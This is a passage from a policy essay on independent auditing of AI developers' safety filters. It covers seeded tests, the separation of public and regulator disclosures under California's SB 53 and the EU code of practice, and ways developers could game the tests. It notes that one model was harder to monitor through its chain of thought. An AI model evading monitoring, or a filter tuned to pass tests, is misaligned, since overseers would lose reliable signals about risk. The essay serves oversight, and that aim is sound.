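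The developer should give its definitions version numbers, state which policy, filter and threshold were in force for each published figure, and archive the old versions. When the policy changes, the auditor can apply both versions to the same sample to separate the effect of the new rules from any real improvement.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) advocates rigorous outside assessment of leading AI companies' safety and security practices. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as large platforms do for their statutory audits in the EU, the auditor has a reason not to upset its client. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry.

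The auditor should also have the final say on whether a request was harmful. Anthropic kept that decision for itself when it reviewed the candidate breaks in Fable 5.1. Agreeing before the test on which requests count as harmful would prevent most disputes about the results, though the two sides might disagree about those labels.

Davies and Bearman report that several developers have already given the non-profit evaluator METR access to internal models and raw chains of thought, under agreed terms, for a pilot assessment. Anthropic has said it would generally try to share information about a model's architecture with evaluators when that information is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but it has also warned about leaks.

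### Why regulators should see more than the public

Some of the most useful results would also help attackers. If a table showed that a filter misses a quarter of requests in one language or about one type of weapon, attackers would know where to start. Bowen and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose detailed results to approved government bodies and to meet a minimum standard for public reports.

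The public could receive the filter's overall recall with its uncertainty interval, the false positive rate, the number of tests, the version numbers and the auditor's statement. The regulator would also see the filter's threshold, its weakest areas and any unfixed failures. Only the auditor would need the unused test requests and the sampled conversations.

The drawback is that the public has to trust the regulator, which was difficult in the dispute over Fable 5. A regulator could publish the withheld details once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a set period if it hasn't.

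### Where SB 53 and the EU code could include these metrics

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, regulates developers of the most capable AI models. It concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident causing more than $1 billion in theft or damage, according to CalMatters (2025). It could therefore cover metrics for filters against biological weapons or major cyberattacks, but not for filters against sexualised images.

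| Duty under SB 53 | What it could include |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and explain any changes within 30 days | A commitment to regular seeded tests, with the definitions they use |
| Publish a transparency report for a new model | Seeded test results, results with and without safeguards, and the auditor's role |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of models | Tests of the systems that monitor a developer's own use of its models |
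| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Details of a serious safeguard failure |

The transparency report is the best place for most of these metrics. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, says large developers must include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement and the other steps they took to follow their frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says they can put this information in the system cards they already publish. But a report that accompanies a new model won't show how the model's filter performs six months later. Developers could fill that gap by promising quarterly results in their frameworks, since *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* lists publishing any changes to the framework among their duties.

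The law also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a confidential channel for large developers to submit their summaries of internal use, according to the bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley. The codified version on CounselStack exempts those summaries and the incident reports from the state's public records law. The summaries don't cover filters on public products, so legislators would have to widen the reporting duty before regulators could routinely receive detailed results about those filters.

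SB 53 doesn't require anyone to verify what developers report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without such a requirement the state may be able to enforce the law only in egregious cases. It quotes a report on AI policy prepared for California, which concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification. A developer could meet its duty to describe third-party involvement by saying there was none.

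The EU's AI Act leaves many details to a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Measure 5.2 of the code's second draft, as quoted by Bowen and colleagues, required a developer's Model Report to compare a model's assessed risk with and without mitigations. They warned that later drafts might not keep this requirement, so the draft shows that regulators considered the comparison practical, but not that developers now have to make it. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that disclosures under the AI Act go directly to regulators, which suits results too sensitive to publish.

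### Preventing developers from optimising for the test

One objection to these proposals is that developers will optimise for whatever they have to publish. Davies and Bearman respond by specifying what information to disclose but not which test to use, so developers have no fixed test to train for. They also recommend several complementary indicators, because gaming one may produce results that are inconsistent with the others.

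But leaving the test open lets developers choose a flattering one. Wei and colleagues warned of this problem in the EU's accuracy rule for platforms. For the same reason, Bommasani and colleagues wanted outsiders to choose the indicators. A seeded test can avoid both problems if the rules fix the metric and the auditor chooses the requests and keeps them secret. A developer can then improve its result only by catching more kinds of harmful requests.

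The auditor should replace the requests regularly but keep some old ones for comparison. If the filter catches 98% of the old requests and only 80% of equally difficult new ones, the developer has probably trained it on the old ones. The developer could also easily game a test by making the filter stricter while the test is running, but publishing the false positive rate for the same month would reveal this.

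Disclosure also doesn't force a developer to act on a bad result. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models, and released it anyway. AISI proposes tying measurements to thresholds, so that a developer strengthens its safeguards or changes how it offers the model when the estimated risk becomes unacceptable.

A threshold makes it more tempting to repeat a test until the filter passes. Suppose a filter must catch at least 270 of 300 seeded requests, or 90%. A filter with a true recall of 88% would pass about one time in six by luck. If the developer could commission four tests and publish only the best result, it would pass about half the time. The auditor should therefore register every test with the regulator before it begins and publish all the results.
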